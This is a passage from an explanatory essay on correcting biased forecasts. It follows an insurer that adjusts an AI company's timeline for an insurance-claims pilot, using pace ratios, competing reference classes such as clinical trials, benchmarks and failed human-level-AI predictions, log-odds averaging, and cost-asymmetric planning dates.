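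The company is 90% confident that the pilot will take between 10 and 14 months. Multiplying both ends by the pace ratio gives 14 to 20 months. The insurer adjusts the company's earlier ranges in the same way and finds that the adjusted ranges contained the true date only half the time. In a bell curve, a range that holds 90% of outcomes is about 2.4 times as wide as one that holds half. Widening the 14-to-20-month range by that factor gives about 10 to 24 months.

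The insurer should stretch the old ranges before counting the misses, because otherwise some misses would reflect the company's usual lateness, which the insurer has already corrected for. The later end of the new range may also need to be even later, since a few projects run far over. About 6% of the 63 light-rail projects in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's data cost at least 143% more than estimated.

### Which class AI belongs to

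The insurer got its pace ratio from the company's own record. Many AI forecasts have no such record behind them, and Flyvbjerg acknowledges that a reference class is harder to choose for an unfamiliar technology. People who expect rapid progress can compare AI to solar panels and other technologies that improved steadily and beat most forecasts. Sceptics can compare it to projects that run late, or to 70 years of predictions about human-level AI.

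The table shows how much this choice matters. For each view, it averages the company's 60% with the base rate from one record discussed earlier, giving the two equal weight in log-odds. For the steadily improving technologies, it uses the benchmark forecasts for 2025, because test scores are AI's closest equivalent to the falling price of solar panels.

| Reference class | Record | Base rate | Combined with 60% |
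|---|---|---|---|
| Projects: clinical trials closing on time | 13% of 536 | 13% | 32% |
| Steady improvement: AI benchmarks reaching the median forecast for 2025 | 4 of 5 | 71% | 66% |
| Promises: dates for human-level AI that had passed by 2012 | 0 of 15 | 6% | 23% |

For the two small samples, the base rate includes one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, a standard adjustment that prevents 0 successes out of 15 from giving a base rate of 0%. The combined estimate ranges from 23% to 66%, much wider than the 26% to 42% the insurer got from the weights it tried.

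All three classes have serious faults. Clinical trials depend on recruiting patients, which has little to do with software. The benchmark record contains only five results, and the forecasters themselves gave their median forecasts an even chance. The failed dates for human-level AI are good evidence that earlier forecasters were too confident, but weaker evidence about when such forecasts will stop failing.

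To justify a class, a forecaster would need to show that the same things decide the outcome in the old cases and the new one. By that standard, "AI" is too broad to belong to any single class. A test score that has risen steadily with more computing power fits well with solar panels. A product launch depends on a team finishing many steps, as a trial or a railway does. A prediction that AI will soon match people at everything most resembles the old promises, particularly if it depends on an idea nobody has had yet. The best comparison for the number of claims staff an insurer will need is earlier software in the same industry. The company's announcement about insurance claims therefore needs at least two classes, one for the capability and one for its adoption.

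The past cases can also help the forecaster decide how broad a class should be. Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that light-rail overruns were statistically similar to those of other railways, so they advised against using light rail alone because that would have discarded useful data. With AI, the forecaster could compare each class with the company's own record. Suppose that six of its last ten comparable claims came true. That result is about 300 times as likely with a true rate of 71% as with one of 13%. Ten separate claims would be enough to rule out the lower rate, but ten claims about the same model would be much weaker evidence.

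The people who made a forecast shouldn't choose the reference class used to correct it. The promoter of Edinburgh's tram compared it to roads and got a lower uplift. Critics of a forecast can also pick a class that gives a larger correction, so it is best to write down the class, and the reason for it, before working out the result. If two classes seem equally good, giving both answers is more honest than choosing one.

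### How corrections go wrong

One risk is correcting for the same optimism more than once. Suppose engineers at the company privately think the chance is 80%, and their managers, who know how earlier forecasts turned out, announce 60%. A newspaper calls it "about even", and a reader who has heard that AI companies exaggerate settles on 25%. The managers, the newspaper and the reader have all corrected for the same bias. Asking the company whether its figure already allows for delay helps. The insurer could also correct twice on its own, by moving the 2029 date back to allow for slow progress and then lowering the 60% because the company is usually late.

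A correction can also go in the wrong direction. In the 2022 tournament, specialists gave four AI results an average chance of about 25%, and all four happened. Someone who halved those forecasts because insiders are usually too hopeful would have worsened their Brier score from 0.58 to 0.77. When an insider is overprecise, the correction should move her forecasts toward 50% from either side. Halving her log-odds, for example, would turn 95% into 81% and 5% into 19%, though readers who distrust insiders tend to forget to raise the low forecasts.

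Another mistake is to treat a motive to exaggerate as proof that the forecast is wrong. Even if the insurer ignores the company's forecast completely because the company wants to sell software, the chance of the capability based on the panel and the trend is still 26%. The company's motive alone doesn't justify lowering it to 10%.

Finally, the best date to plan for can differ from the most likely date, because being early and being late can have very different costs. Suppose the insurer has to train staff to supervise the pilot, and each month of being unprepared costs nine times as much as each month of having staff trained too early. It should then be ready by the date at which there is a 10% chance that the pilot has already arrived, since 1/(1 + 9) is 10%. If the range of 10 to 24 months follows a bell curve, that date is about 12 months away, the same as the company's original forecast.

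A second insurer plans to stop hiring claims staff once the pilot arrives. Each month too early would cost it nine times as much as each month too late, so it should wait until there is a 90% chance that the pilot has arrived, in about 23 months. The two insurers should act almost a year apart, even though both expect the pilot in 17 months.
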